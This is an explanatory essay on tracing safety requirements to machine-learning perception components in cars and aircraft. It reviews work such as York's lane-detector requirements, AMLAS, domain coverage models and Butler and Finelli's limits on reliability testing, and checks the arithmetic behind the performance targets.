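The people who write a safety case have to deal with a missing link, but it does not automatically defeat the case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the British consultancy Adelard, wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. The templates include "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim in the argument. The team collected many of them at two workshops with experts. One defeater is "Traceability of requirements to ML is unclear".

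They explain that a team can trace a requirement to training data, training settings and tests, but typically not to the parts of the model that deal with it. The team can therefore show that the system handles particular examples, but not that it meets the requirement in general. Labelling groups of images by related hazard helps show that the data includes rare cases, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the network may still not handle all such cases.

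Their main remedy is to link more test cases and simulations to each requirement. They also suggest rewriting the requirements to state more clearly what the system can and cannot detect, even if this limits where people may use it. When the system changes, they recommend regression tests, which check that the new version has not become worse, and a gradual release that starts with limited use.

These measures are sensible, but they mostly strengthen the link between requirements and tests, which had not been lost. Running more tests does not reveal what else the network has learned. Narrowing the requirement seems more useful, because engineers then have less to prove in the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence may reduce a defeater's impact without removing it. In their worked example for changes to a system, the doubt about re-verifying the learned part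 remains in the finished argument.

### Does the loss need repairing?

Many researchers want to replace the missing links. Devanbu and colleagues called for traceability to be "fundamentally rethought" for deep learning, and Aravantinos and Diehl proposed tracing to data and to engineers' decisions instead of to weights. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to show that an AI system's decisions can be traced to requirements.

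In his 2023 talk, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace instead called the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to machine learning, because the layers, neurons, weights and individual lines of code do not represent design choices that anyone could trace to specific requirements. He thinks the important question is how to show that training has not introduced unintended behaviour. He would examine how the network responds to inputs between its training examples, to small disturbances and to conditions near the edge of the operational design domain (ODD).

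The evidence Cofer asks for depends on a part's design assurance level (DAL), which aviation uses to grade the rigour the part needs, from A (the strictest) to E. At level D, where a failure would have minor effects, he says assurance already treats software as a black box and requires no evidence about unintended functions. For a neural network at this level, he would add a description of the ODD, the data sets and the network's basic design. For stricter levels, he would at first accept only simple networks with a few numerical inputs, which engineers can check by mathematical proof or extremely dense testing.

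His argument is convincing for such networks. Traceability helps engineers find problems, and they don't need it if they can find the same problems more directly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that divides the possible inputs into a finite grid, runs the network on every point and compares the answers with tables of correct ones. The method stores every deviation, so it misses no unintended behaviour on the grid. Engineers could also repeat the comparison after retraining and list what had changed. They still would not know why the network gave a wrong answer, but this matters less when they have a complete list of the wrong answers.

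The method needs a manageable number of inputs and a correct answer for each, and a camera provides neither. Even a 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰, and no table records which of them show a pedestrian. Cofer acknowledges that complex networks cannot yet meet his objectives for stricter levels and that perception is the hardest use to verify. Setting traceability aside for a detector like SMIRK's therefore leaves his question about unintended behaviour unanswered.

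## How far down can a safety requirement be traced?

Engineers cannot trace a safety requirement to particular weights, but they can trace it to the network as a whole, as a score that the trained model must reach. The hard part is showing that the score follows from the safety requirement. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) noted that researchers rarely justify this link. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found the same gap in safety cases for automated driving, which contain safety requirements for the vehicle and performance requirements for the component but no argument connecting the two.

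*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) works through the whole chain of safety requirements for a lane detector. The paper is short and leaves the full derivations to later work, so readers have to reconstruct some steps from the numbers.

### From the motorway to the camera image

The York system keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7 metres wide, and the car travels at a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h). A camera films the road, and a neural network finds the lane markings in each frame. A tracker uses the markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers accordingly.

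| Level | Task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| System | Keep the car inside the safe area of the road | Failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Estimate the car's sideways position | Error not above 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | Fill in markings the network has not found | For at most 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Report markings in the right place, with few false or missing ones | The same 0.66 m, and fewer than 94 frames in a row with no marking reported |
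| Model | Reach set scores | Accuracy at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared error below 0.66 m |

The system limit allows one failure in 100 million hours. Perception gets a little under half of that. The York team based this share on published failure rates for components of autonomous vehicles. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a more formal way to divide such a limit among components, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

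The 0.66-metre figure comes from the geometry of the road. A car in the centre of the lane has 0.95 metres free on each side. If the position estimate is wrong by 0.66 metres and the controller follows it exactly, 0.29 metres remain on one side. The team treats 0.94 seconds as 94 frames, so the camera must deliver 100 frames per second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

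The chain of requirements resembles ordinary engineering down to this level. A reviewer who doubts the 0.66 metres can ask for the lane width and repeat the calculation.

### A template for the requirement

Engineers often write requirements with a sentence template, such as the well-known EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), so that nobody forgets a condition. In EARS, the lane detector's requirement would be "When markings are visible, the lane detector shall send their positions to the tracker." This does not specify how accurate the positions must be, how often the detector may be wrong, or in which conditions the requirement applies. FRET, a NASA tool, has a more formal template, but its designers made it for conventional components whose requirements need no failure rate.

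The York team extended FRET's template with fields for the missing information. A requirement for the lane detector could then read: "On a motorway in sunshine (the context), when markings are visible (the condition), the sideways error of the reported markings (the metric) shall not exceed 0.66 metres (the acceptance criterion) for more than 143 consecutive frames (the input number)." The template also adds, at the end, a permitted probability of failure and a level of confidence, which reflects how uncertain the requirement itself is. The team leaves the details of confidence to later work.

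The template mainly helps reviewers see at once whether the number of frames or the context is missing, but it doesn't show whether the numbers are right.

The team wrote four requirements of this kind for the ML component. One limits the position error of the left and right markings. Another covers false detections and excludes anything shorter than 30 centimetres, such as debris or fragments of worn paint. The other two cover missed markings and long stretches in which the detector reports nothing. The team considers a missed marking more dangerous than a false one that lies farther out than the real one, because a miss can make the car drift off the road.

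### What the scores measure

A developer can't train a network on these four requirements directly, so the team translated them into scores that are standard in machine learning. Suppose the detector processes 10,000 frames, which is 100 seconds of driving:

| | Detector reports a marking | Detector reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Marking present | 7,360 (true positives) | 640 (false negatives) |
| No marking present | 30 (false positives) | 1,970 (true negatives) |

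Accuracy is the share of all frames that the detector gets right, here 9,330 out of 10,000, or 0.933. Recall is the share of real markings that the detector finds, 7,360 out of 8,000, or 0.920. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct, 7,360 out of 7,390, or 0.996. This detector meets all three York limits.

Safety depends on when the 640 misses occur. If they are scattered, the tracker can bridge each gap with markings from the preceding frames. If they are consecutive, the car drives for 6.4 seconds and almost 200 metres without a detected marking, but the tracker may fill in for only 0.94 seconds. Accuracy, recall and precision are the same in both cases.

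Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) survey the field in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They cite Berry for the point that high recall does not directly mean safe operation. They add that the relationship between recall and safety depends on the operating context, which makes good safety metrics hard to develop.

### Checking the arithmetic

The York team could only get from runs of bad frames to scores by assuming something about how errors cluster, and they seem to have made two different assumptions.

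The detector must not go 94 frames in a row without reporting a marking. From this the team concludes that it may report nothing in at most 79.8% of frames. They do not show the calculation, but the number fits this one:

0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

The right-hand side is the probability that the team allows for a whole run of bad frames. Multiplying 0.798 by itself 94 times is correct only if the frames are independent. But the car moves only 31 centimetres between frames, so consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and glare that hides a marking in one will probably hide it in the next. The 79.8% also includes frames with no marking to find, and their number depends on the road, so training cannot reduce it.

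For wrong answers, meaning false positives and false negatives together, the team drops independence. They assume that the probability of failure, P, grows by 5% with every frame, and require the total over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They call this a conservative model, but give no measurements to support the 5%. Their result is that P must be below 0.027. Multiplying the 143 growing probabilities reproduces it:

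P × 1.05P × 1.05²P × … × 1.05¹⁴²P < 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

However, with P at 0.027, the factors exceed 1 after about 75 frames, and the last is about 28. A probability cannot be greater than 1, so this product is not a probability either. The table shows how much the permitted failure rate changes with the assumption, but only the 2.7% is the York team's own figure.

| Assumption about 143 frames in a row | Highest permitted failure rate per frame |
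|---|---|
| Frames fail independently | 86% |
| Failure probability grows by 5% per frame and stops at 1 | 24% |
| Failure probability grows by 5% per frame without a limit | 2.7% |
| The detector fails in all 143 frames or in none | 0.00000006% |

Depending on the row, the same safety limit therefore allows a detector that is wrong in most frames or requires one that is almost never wrong. To choose between the rows, engineers would need to know how this detector's errors cluster on real roads, which they cannot derive from the system requirement.

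A failure rate of 2.7% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. The team then relaxes this to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors, citing validation results and other safeguards in the design. The relaxation may be reasonable, since the tracker does bridge short gaps, but it is a judgement, and the paper contains no figures for the safeguards or the results that an assessor could check.

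The accuracy limit makes no difference, because any detector with a recall of 0.910 and a precision of 0.995 has an accuracy of at least 0.906 and so meets it automatically. The limits on recall and precision also don't guarantee the 2.7% from which the team partly derived them. The detector in the example above meets both limits but is wrong in 6.7% of frames.

The conversion from hours to runs of frames is also unexplained. The limit on perception failure is a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the calculations use a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per run. An hour contains 360,000 frames, or about 2,500 separate runs of 143. If each run fails with the maximum allowed probability, the total is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 300 times the hourly limit.

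The last score, mean squared error, measures how precisely the detector places the markings it finds. It is the average of the squared detection errors, so its unit is square metres, but the team limits it to 0.66 metres, the same figure as in the perception requirement. If the limit means 0.66 square metres, a detector that is off by 0.8 metres in every frame would pass, because 0.8² is 0.64, even though it would violate the perception requirement in every frame.

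Engineers could fix the units by squaring the limit, which gives about 0.44 square metres, but a detector could still pass with a long run of large errors. If it is off by 2 metres for 150 frames in a row and exactly right for the next 1,350, the mean squared error is 0.4 square metres, so the detector passes even though the car has been steering by the wrong position for a second and a half.

Most of these faults can be fixed, and the paper helpfully includes enough numbers for readers to find them. A better calculation would still need an assumption about clustering.

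### Failures that repeat

Shahbeigi and colleagues themselves state a more basic limit. Some failures are systematic, meaning a particular kind of input triggers them every time, for instance because the training data had a gap. They say such failures can persist with certainty until someone fixes them, and that developers cannot deal with them "through probabilistic guarantees alone". If testers find a reproducible failure, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the developers must repeat the safety process.

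If the network mistakes a repaired seam in the asphalt for a lane marking, it will probably do so in frame after frame, and other cars with the same network are likely to make the same mistake there. The failure rate per hour then depends mostly on how often cars pass such seams.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an aviation example that makes the assumption about independence easier to see. It derives requirements for a network that spots "No Entry" signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The pilot remains the main safeguard, so the target is much less strict than York's, allowing at most two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images of each sign, and ordinary code confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

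If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the sign in seven or more of the 12 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵. This is below the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, so Pai sets the permitted miss rate at 0.1 per image and the recall at 0.9. But if the images are so alike that the network misses the sign in either all 12 or none, the same miss rate means it overlooks one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target rate.

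Pai acknowledges that images from one video are not independent, but defends assuming independence to set the requirements, provided that engineers do not also rely on it to check that the system meets them. For that check, they must test the component on realistic sequences of images, including against the original target of two in 10,000. This division is sensible, but it means a recall of 0.9 is only a design goal. The evidence for safety has to come from testing the whole component, which is far harder when the limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

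### Dividing up the operating conditions

An average can also hide poor performance in certain conditions. Suppose it rains during a tenth of all driving, and the lane detector has a recall of 0.99 in the dry and 0.40 in the rain. Its overall recall is 0.931, which is above York's minimum of 0.910, even though it is unsafe to use in the rain.

The York team addresses this by splitting the operational design domain (ODD) into partial operational domains (PODs), each covering a subset of conditions, such as a motorway in sunshine. Engineers start with one POD and create others by changing one attribute at a time, for instance from sun to rain. Each model requirement lists the PODs in which the detector must meet it, and together the PODs must cover everything in the ODD that affects the model. In the example, the detector would fail the requirement in the rain POD whatever its overall score.

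Engineers have to decide which attributes matter. The team suggests that road surface quality does, while air temperature may not. Engineers should record any attribute they leave out, so that a reviewer can compare the PODs with the full ODD. As they add PODs, they may discover attributes nobody had considered, and then they have to revise both the PODs and the requirements.

The number of PODs grows quickly. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to faults and wear in a car's camera. It lists 22 factors, such as lens scratches, ageing electronics and a distorting windscreen, and gives each one two or three states. A scratch, for example, can be negligible, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The paper sorts the factors into five groups and lists the combinations within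 each group, leaving out contradictory ones, which gives 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations.

Each situation leads to a requirement, so engineers would have 252 requirements if they treated the groups separately. If they also combined situations across groups, they would have about 80 million, even without considering rain or the road surface. The researchers leave this problem for future work and want to find ways to identify the most critical PODs.

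PODs are the most useful part of the York approach, because they show differences that a single score hides and do not depend on the doubtful arithmetic. They also let engineers trace requirements to data, since each POD describes images that the data sets should contain. But errors can still cluster inside a POD. A detector could do well on sunny motorways in general and fail on every sunny stretch with a certain kind of asphalt. Engineers would notice this only if they had already made asphalt type an attribute.

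### Human eyesight as the standard

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base requirements on what people can see instead of on an accident rate. They propose that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

To find out which changes people tolerate, the researchers showed about 2,000 participants images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. They had altered many of the images in one of eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. They measured each alteration on a scale of visual change from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1, and looked for the point at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost, this point was 0.84. The resulting requirement is that frost must not reduce a network's accuracy when the visual change is at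 most 0.84. Under a second requirement, the network must give the same answers as it did before the alteration, whether or not they were right. A tester can check this without labelled images.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, though many came close. On images with frost, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, fell only from 99.6% to 99.1%.

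These limits have a clearer origin than York's 0.889, because anyone can repeat the experiment. They also cover strong distortions, whereas many robustness tests use changes too small for people to notice. But they apply only to images like those in the experiment. For a set of small, blurry pictures, the limit for frost was 0.61 rather than 0.84, so a car maker would need new experiments for its own camera and task.

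The requirements also don't specify how often a car may crash. A network could match people on every altered image and still be too unreliable to meet a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, because people make mistakes too. Hu and colleagues treat the network as a black box throughout, so the requirements can again be traced only to the behaviour of the whole model.

### Rules that cover every input

Scores describe a network's average performance, but some useful rules apply to every input. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call a set of such rules a partial specification. For a pedestrian detector, it excludes some answers without completely defining a pedestrian. One rule is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, so the detector should not label anything taller as one. Another kind of rule, an invariant, lists changes that must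 not alter the answer. For example, a pedestrian is still a pedestrian when the figure moves to another part of the image.

Engineers can check the training data against these rules, penalise violations during training, and try to prove that the finished network obeys them. They can also check each output against the rules while the car is driving, which is the purpose of SMIRK's rule that pedestrians do not fly.

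For the lane detector, a rule could require the left and right markings to be about 3.7 metres apart. Ordinary code could check this in every frame, and the rule could be traced to that code as usual. The check would catch a detector that mistook a strip of debris in the middle of the lane for the left marking, but not one that placed both markings 0.8 metres too far to the left.

Rules for recognising people are hard to write. Salay and Czarnecki consider the rule that a standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. To apply it, a program has to recognise heads and legs in the pixels, and these are as hard to define as pedestrians. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem. A partial solution is to describe the body as a jointed wire frame, which people can understand and a program can compare with an image, although such models still learn partly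 from examples.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a specification would help with ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars. They assessed the methods the standard recommends, giving more weight to the strongly recommended ones. If engineers had a specification but nobody could read the network, they could use 97% of the testing methods but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspections and walkthroughs of the design and code.

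## What can be traced in place of code?

A neural network's weights come from a training program, not from low-level requirements, so Aravantinos and Diehl propose that engineers instead trace requirements to the information that program needs. This information is the training data, the network's architecture and what they call the learning configuration, which is everything else that affects training. The learning configuration includes the loss function, the number of training steps, the software versions and the random seed, a number that fixes the arbitrary starting weights.

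Teams easily lose track of which version of a data set produced which weights, and recording the link prevents that. Aravantinos and Diehl also considered linking each weight to the images that influenced it most, which training software could do automatically. They rejected the idea because a reviewer who followed such a link still wouldn't know what the weight does.

It is harder to show why a particular set of images or a particular architecture suits the requirement. One suggested method covers the images, and another covers the engineers' design decisions.

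### A reason for every image

One example is the requirement to recognise obstacles in an urban setting. Every image in the data set shows a city street, so a team could trace all of them to the requirement, but this would not justify including any particular image or reveal a missing one. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a document, the domain coverage model, which divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each image traces to a part, which traces to the requirement.

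Suppose a team sorts 20,000 images this way:

| Part of the domain | Images | What a reviewer might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way street | 15,000 | The part is too broad, and the team should divide it |
| One-way street | 4,600 | The team has covered this part, at least in number |
| Roundabout | 400 | The team may need more images |
| Motorway inside the city limits | 0 | The team forgot it, or does not consider it urban |

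The empty row is the most useful because it makes the team decide what "urban" means. The other rows depend on how many images are too many or too few for one part, which Aravantinos and Diehl do not specify.

Counting images can also mislead, because all 400 roundabout images could come from the same roundabout. Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026), in *Towards Safer Cities*, counted places instead, by looking up the GPS positions from two public driving data sets in OpenStreetMap. The widely used nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, contained only four roundabouts, and TruckScenes, recorded from a truck in Bavaria, contained ten. They found 33 roundabouts that trucks can use within 10 kilometres of central Darmstadt, so they knew where to record more. A map does not help with roadworks or other road users, which matter most for an obstacle detector. A team has to film these as it meets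 them.

Aravantinos and Diehl allow a team to write the domain coverage model after collecting the data, because the right level of detail depends on the data. This is practical but risky. If none of the team's images show a wheelchair user, a model built from those images may omit wheelchair users too, and checking the data against the model would then not reveal the gap.

The SAFECOMP conference rejected their paper in 2019, and they published the reviews with it. One reviewer objected that tracing images to parts of the domain "does not give any confidence" that the trained network will meet its requirement. The objection is correct, because the 400 images show that the network had an opportunity to learn about roundabouts, but it may not have learned to recognise obstacles there.

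### A record of trial and error

Engineers usually arrive at an architecture by trial and error, and often the only justification for the final version is that it scored better than the one before. Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing each version to its predecessor and to the score that shows the improvement. The project uses a single metric, which should suit the function. For example, the metric could penalize mistaking a pedestrian for a car but not the reverse. If the team changes the metric later, it has to recheck the whole chain of versions.

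Suppose version 1 of the urban detector misses 12% of obstacles. Version 2 has two more layers and misses 9%. Version 3 uses a different loss function and misses 10%, so the team goes back to version 2. From a record of these changes and results, a reviewer can see why the network has the extra layers, but not why they help. A 9% miss rate may also still be far too high.

The reviewer who had criticised the data traces called this part an "excellent combination" of design and testing traceability. But Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by delivering only the last version and claiming that it was the first, a problem they left unsolved. They considered making every project start from an approved simple network and limiting each change to, say, one added layer, but such a limit could rule out good designs because some networks improve only once they have enough layers.

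Hidden trials matter because some versions of a network score well by luck. Suppose a team trains 100 networks that would each miss 7% of obstacles in the long run, and tests each on 1,000 obstacles. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best network will appear to miss about 5%. An assessor who sees only that network has no reason to doubt its score, although it would probably miss about 7% on new images.

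Later work has made such records harder to alter. Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, present FG-Trac, software that logs how a training run uses each image. It condenses the log into a short digital fingerprint and stores the fingerprint on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. If someone edits a single entry, the log no longer matches the fingerprint. But a developer can still run 99 trials with the logging off and record only the hundredth, so FG-Trac does not solve the problem Aravantinos and Diehl described.

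### From safety requirements to data requirements

The University of York's method for assuring machine learning, AMLAS, gives the data a more definite role. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the method on a stop-sign detector. The safety requirements are that the detector detects a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, reports a non-existent sign in less than 1% of frames, and places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

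The York team combines these into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score reflects missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes together, so the team still has to show that 0.90 is enough for each safety requirement. The detector must also reach the target as rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign vary. From these requirements the team derives requirements for the data, under four headings:

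| Property | Requirement | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the car's camera and show signs used in the UK | Argues that a different camera is comparable, and removes signs found only in Germany, where the images come from |
| Accuracy | Each label box encloses the whole stop sign, even if something partly hides it | Trains the people who draw the boxes and checks a random sample |
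| Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code appears equally often | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | The images include every realistic combination of conditions | Adds synthetic images because there is too little heavy rain |

This goes further than a domain coverage model, which would not reveal that half the boxes were in the wrong place. It also leaves a record that people can challenge. A reviewer could ask, for instance, whether synthetic rain is similar enough to real rain for the detector, or whether the car needs to distinguish the wildlife warnings the team merged.

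Completeness is the hardest of the four to achieve. The six conditions have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations before the team removes impossible ones. York's partial operational domains have the same problem. The example also does not specify how many images each combination needs. In a case study in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025), reviewers check whether 10,000 images are statistically sufficient for the intended operating conditions.

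AMLAS addresses the reviewer's objection with verification data that is separate from the training data. People independent of the developers collect and manage this data, and nobody uses it until the developers consider a model ready for release. It deliberately includes difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. Any confidence that the detector meets its requirement comes mainly from these tests. The data requirements give engineers a reason to expect the detector to pass, and indicate where to look if it fails.

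Independent verification data also make hidden trials less harmful, because a network that scored best by luck will probably do worse on images that weren't used to choose it. AMLAS also requires a development log with the reasons for each design decision, but a dishonest developer could leave trials out of that too.

### Why teams struggle to specify data

Data requirements are harder to write in industry than the stop-sign example suggests. In interviews with ten practitioners and researchers who work with safety-critical machine learning, six said they lacked requirements for how varied or complete the data should be. One had instructions to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant in practice. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

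Four interviewees said they had no guidelines for selecting data, a task that can depend on unwritten habits. Three blamed an unclear description of where the system would operate, and five said the safety standards their companies used did not help. Aravantinos and Diehl left the same gaps when they did not define "too many" and "too few".

The interviewees had similar trouble with runtime monitors, which check a network's inputs or outputs while the system is in use. For example, a monitor can reject images that are too dark only if someone specifies how dark is too dark, which the data requirements should already do. Five interviewees struggled to define such conditions. Many networks report a confidence score with each answer, but the interviewees did not know what score would mean the answer was right.

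Four interviewees could not predict how the model might fail because they could not see inside it. In one case, the supplier did not want to disclose the details. Monitors also have drawbacks. They need computing power, and a car has little to spare. One interviewee said that a second check on the detector's output reduces the share of real objects the system reports. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are.

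### From airspace to network inputs

EASA, the European aviation regulator, wants developers to describe the operating conditions of both the whole system and its ML component. It calls the system's conditions the operational domain and uses ODD only for the component's. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, gives a more precise trace by linking the two for PYCASX. This program warns pilots of an impending collision and advises them how to avoid it.

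PYCASX operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the network that gives vertical advice needs only the difference in height between the two aircraft, not their absolute altitude. This difference can be up to 10,000 feet in either direction. An assessor can check this figure because each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network's inputs extend to 60 seconds before the aircraft come too close. If one climbs and the other descends at full rate, their relative height changes by 10,000 feet in that minute. The assessor can then check whether the training data include the full range.

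The trace also makes assumptions visible. In the table for the vertical network, the pilot's reaction time and the GPS error are both zero. Werner and colleagues took the reaction time from earlier research, but no pilot reacts instantly. Because the reaction time has its own row, a reviewer can object to it before anyone trains the network.

However, the trace ends at the network's inputs. Werner and colleagues explain that the operating conditions influence the architecture only indirectly, through the type of data engineers collect. They assessed their work against 11 of EASA's requirements and judged that it fully met eight and partly met three, but they say it is not a complete assurance case. Collision avoidance is also a favourable example, because its inputs are quantities such as height and speed rather than pixels.

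Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the opposite direction and derive the operating conditions from recorded data. They compare any new condition with each recorded one and compute a similarity between 0 and 1, which falls with distance. They then combine the similarities *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on into one score:

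score = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)(1 − *a*₃)…

If a condition has a similarity of 0.6 to one record, 0.5 to another and almost none to the rest, its score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The condition belongs to the derived domain if its score reaches a set threshold.

A test of this method used more than 600,000 recorded states for vertical collision avoidance, where the true domain was already known. Over 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were in the domain. But at the calibrated threshold, it accepted only 59% of the test conditions that were in the domain, because the recordings did not cover large parts of it.

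A team could use this method to find where its intended domain lacks data. It should not replace the intended domain with the result, because the data would then meet the requirement by definition. Christensen and colleagues warn that the derived domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If the recordings include a dangerous condition, the derived domain will include it too.

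### How a network was made and what it does

All these traces record how engineers made a network, not what the network does. A low-level requirement covers both. For example, a programmer could write the code for SMIRK's collision timer from its low-level requirement, and anyone could use the same requirement to work out which distances and speeds must trigger an alert.

An engineer who has the training data, architecture and learning configuration should be able to train the same network again. But nobody can work out from them whether the urban detector will recognise a cyclist behind a parked van. The engineer has to run the network to find out.

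Changing only the random seed produces a different network with an equally good record. In the stop-sign example, Paterson and colleagues describe training many different networks, several of which meet the requirements. Each of these has the same images as its justification, even if one has trouble with signs in fog and another with damaged signs.

Such a trace is therefore more useful for finding gaps than for showing that the detector works. If the data contain no roundabouts, engineers have good reason to doubt that the detector works there. But even with thousands of roundabout images, the detector may have learned something useless, such as a link between obstacles and the shadows in those particular images. The trace would not reveal this unintended function, because every image would still have its proper place in the domain coverage model.

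FG-Trac provides a limited link between training data and behaviour by estimating which training images pushed the network towards a given answer and which pushed it away. At several stages of training, it compares how a training image and the test image would change the weights. Suppose a network has two weights, and reducing the error on a test image means changing them in the proportion (2, 1). A training image that would change them in the proportion (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so it helps. One that would change them in the proportion (−1, 0) scores −2, so it works against the correct answer.

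After a failure, engineers could use these scores to find mislabeled images. But the scores concern one answer at a time, and someone has to choose which answers to examine. They do not show how the network will respond to untested images.

### Models trained by someone else

A team that did not train its network from scratch may not even have a record of how the network was made. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that their method does not cover a network first trained for another purpose and then adapted, because the earlier versions had a different task.

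AMLAS allows developers to reuse weights from another model if they can justify it. In the stop-sign example, they could start with weights from an autonomous truck's perception system, arguing that trucks and cars encounter similar scenes, and record this in the development log. They can trace the images they add themselves, but the earlier images also shaped the weights. If the developers have never seen those images, they cannot check whether the images met any of the four data requirements.

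The argument from similarity is weaker for a general-purpose model, since its supplier did not train it for any one setting. Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not generative models such as large language models. A buyer who has access to such a model only through an interface can still record its version, the instructions given to it and the reasons for choosing it.

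Suppliers may have commercial reasons for withholding this information. Aravantinos and Diehl foresaw that a full history of versions could reveal trade secrets. FG-Trac could reduce this risk because it publishes only the fingerprint and keeps the log private. A supplier could show the log to an independent assessor, who would check that nobody had altered it. This would work only if the supplier had installed the software before training, so it does not help with models already on the market.

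A buyer who cannot see the supplier's training images can still apply the domain coverage model to test images. This might show, for example, that a purchased detector misses obstacles in 60 of 400 roundabout images. If the test images are public, however, the supplier may have trained the detector on them, which would inflate its score. The buyer cannot check this, so the test images should be unpublished.

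## Can testing from the outside be enough?

A driving examiner assesses learners by watching them drive, without examining how their brains work. Afterwards, police and insurers judge them by what happens on the road. Engineers could treat a neural network in much the same way. They would run it in the conditions of its operational design domain (ODD), use the results to calculate how often it might still fail, and add safeguards for the remaining failures.

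Testing from the outside lets engineers measure the behaviour that injures people. A test drive can also reveal a fault no one thought to look for, whereas a reviewer studying a design usually has particular faults in mind. The results also don't depend on interpreting the network's weights correctly. However, this approach requires a large amount of testing.

### How many failure-free hours?

Suppose a detector faces *n* pedestrians and misses none. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers do not know *p*, but they can rule out values that would make the clean result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest miss rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

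(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left-hand side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, *np* must be about 3, which gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 pedestrians without a miss, testers can claim a miss rate below 1%, and after 3,000 a rate below 0.1%. The same formula works for hours of driving. To show that a car fails less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, York's limit for keeping in lane, engineers need 3 × 10⁸ hours without a failure. That is roughly 34,000 cars driving day and night for a year. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours instead.

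*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, argues that black-box testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical systems need, even for ordinary software. In one example, a system is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. The paper also examines a method in which developers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. For six experimental programs, finding just the last bug that needed fixing would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

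The amount of testing needed depends on how often the system makes decisions. The figure of 1.14 million years is for a system that handles ten inputs per second. If the system handled one input a day, and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. Testing from the outside is therefore realistic for a network that makes decisions only occasionally, but not for a lane detector, which processes 100 frames per second.

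Butler and Finelli assumed that a project could rarely afford more than ten test systems. A company can now run thousands of copies of a network in simulation, so 300 million hours of testing is no longer absurd. But the simulated scenes would have to resemble real ones and occur about as often as real ones do on the road, and a simulator contains only what somebody has built into it.

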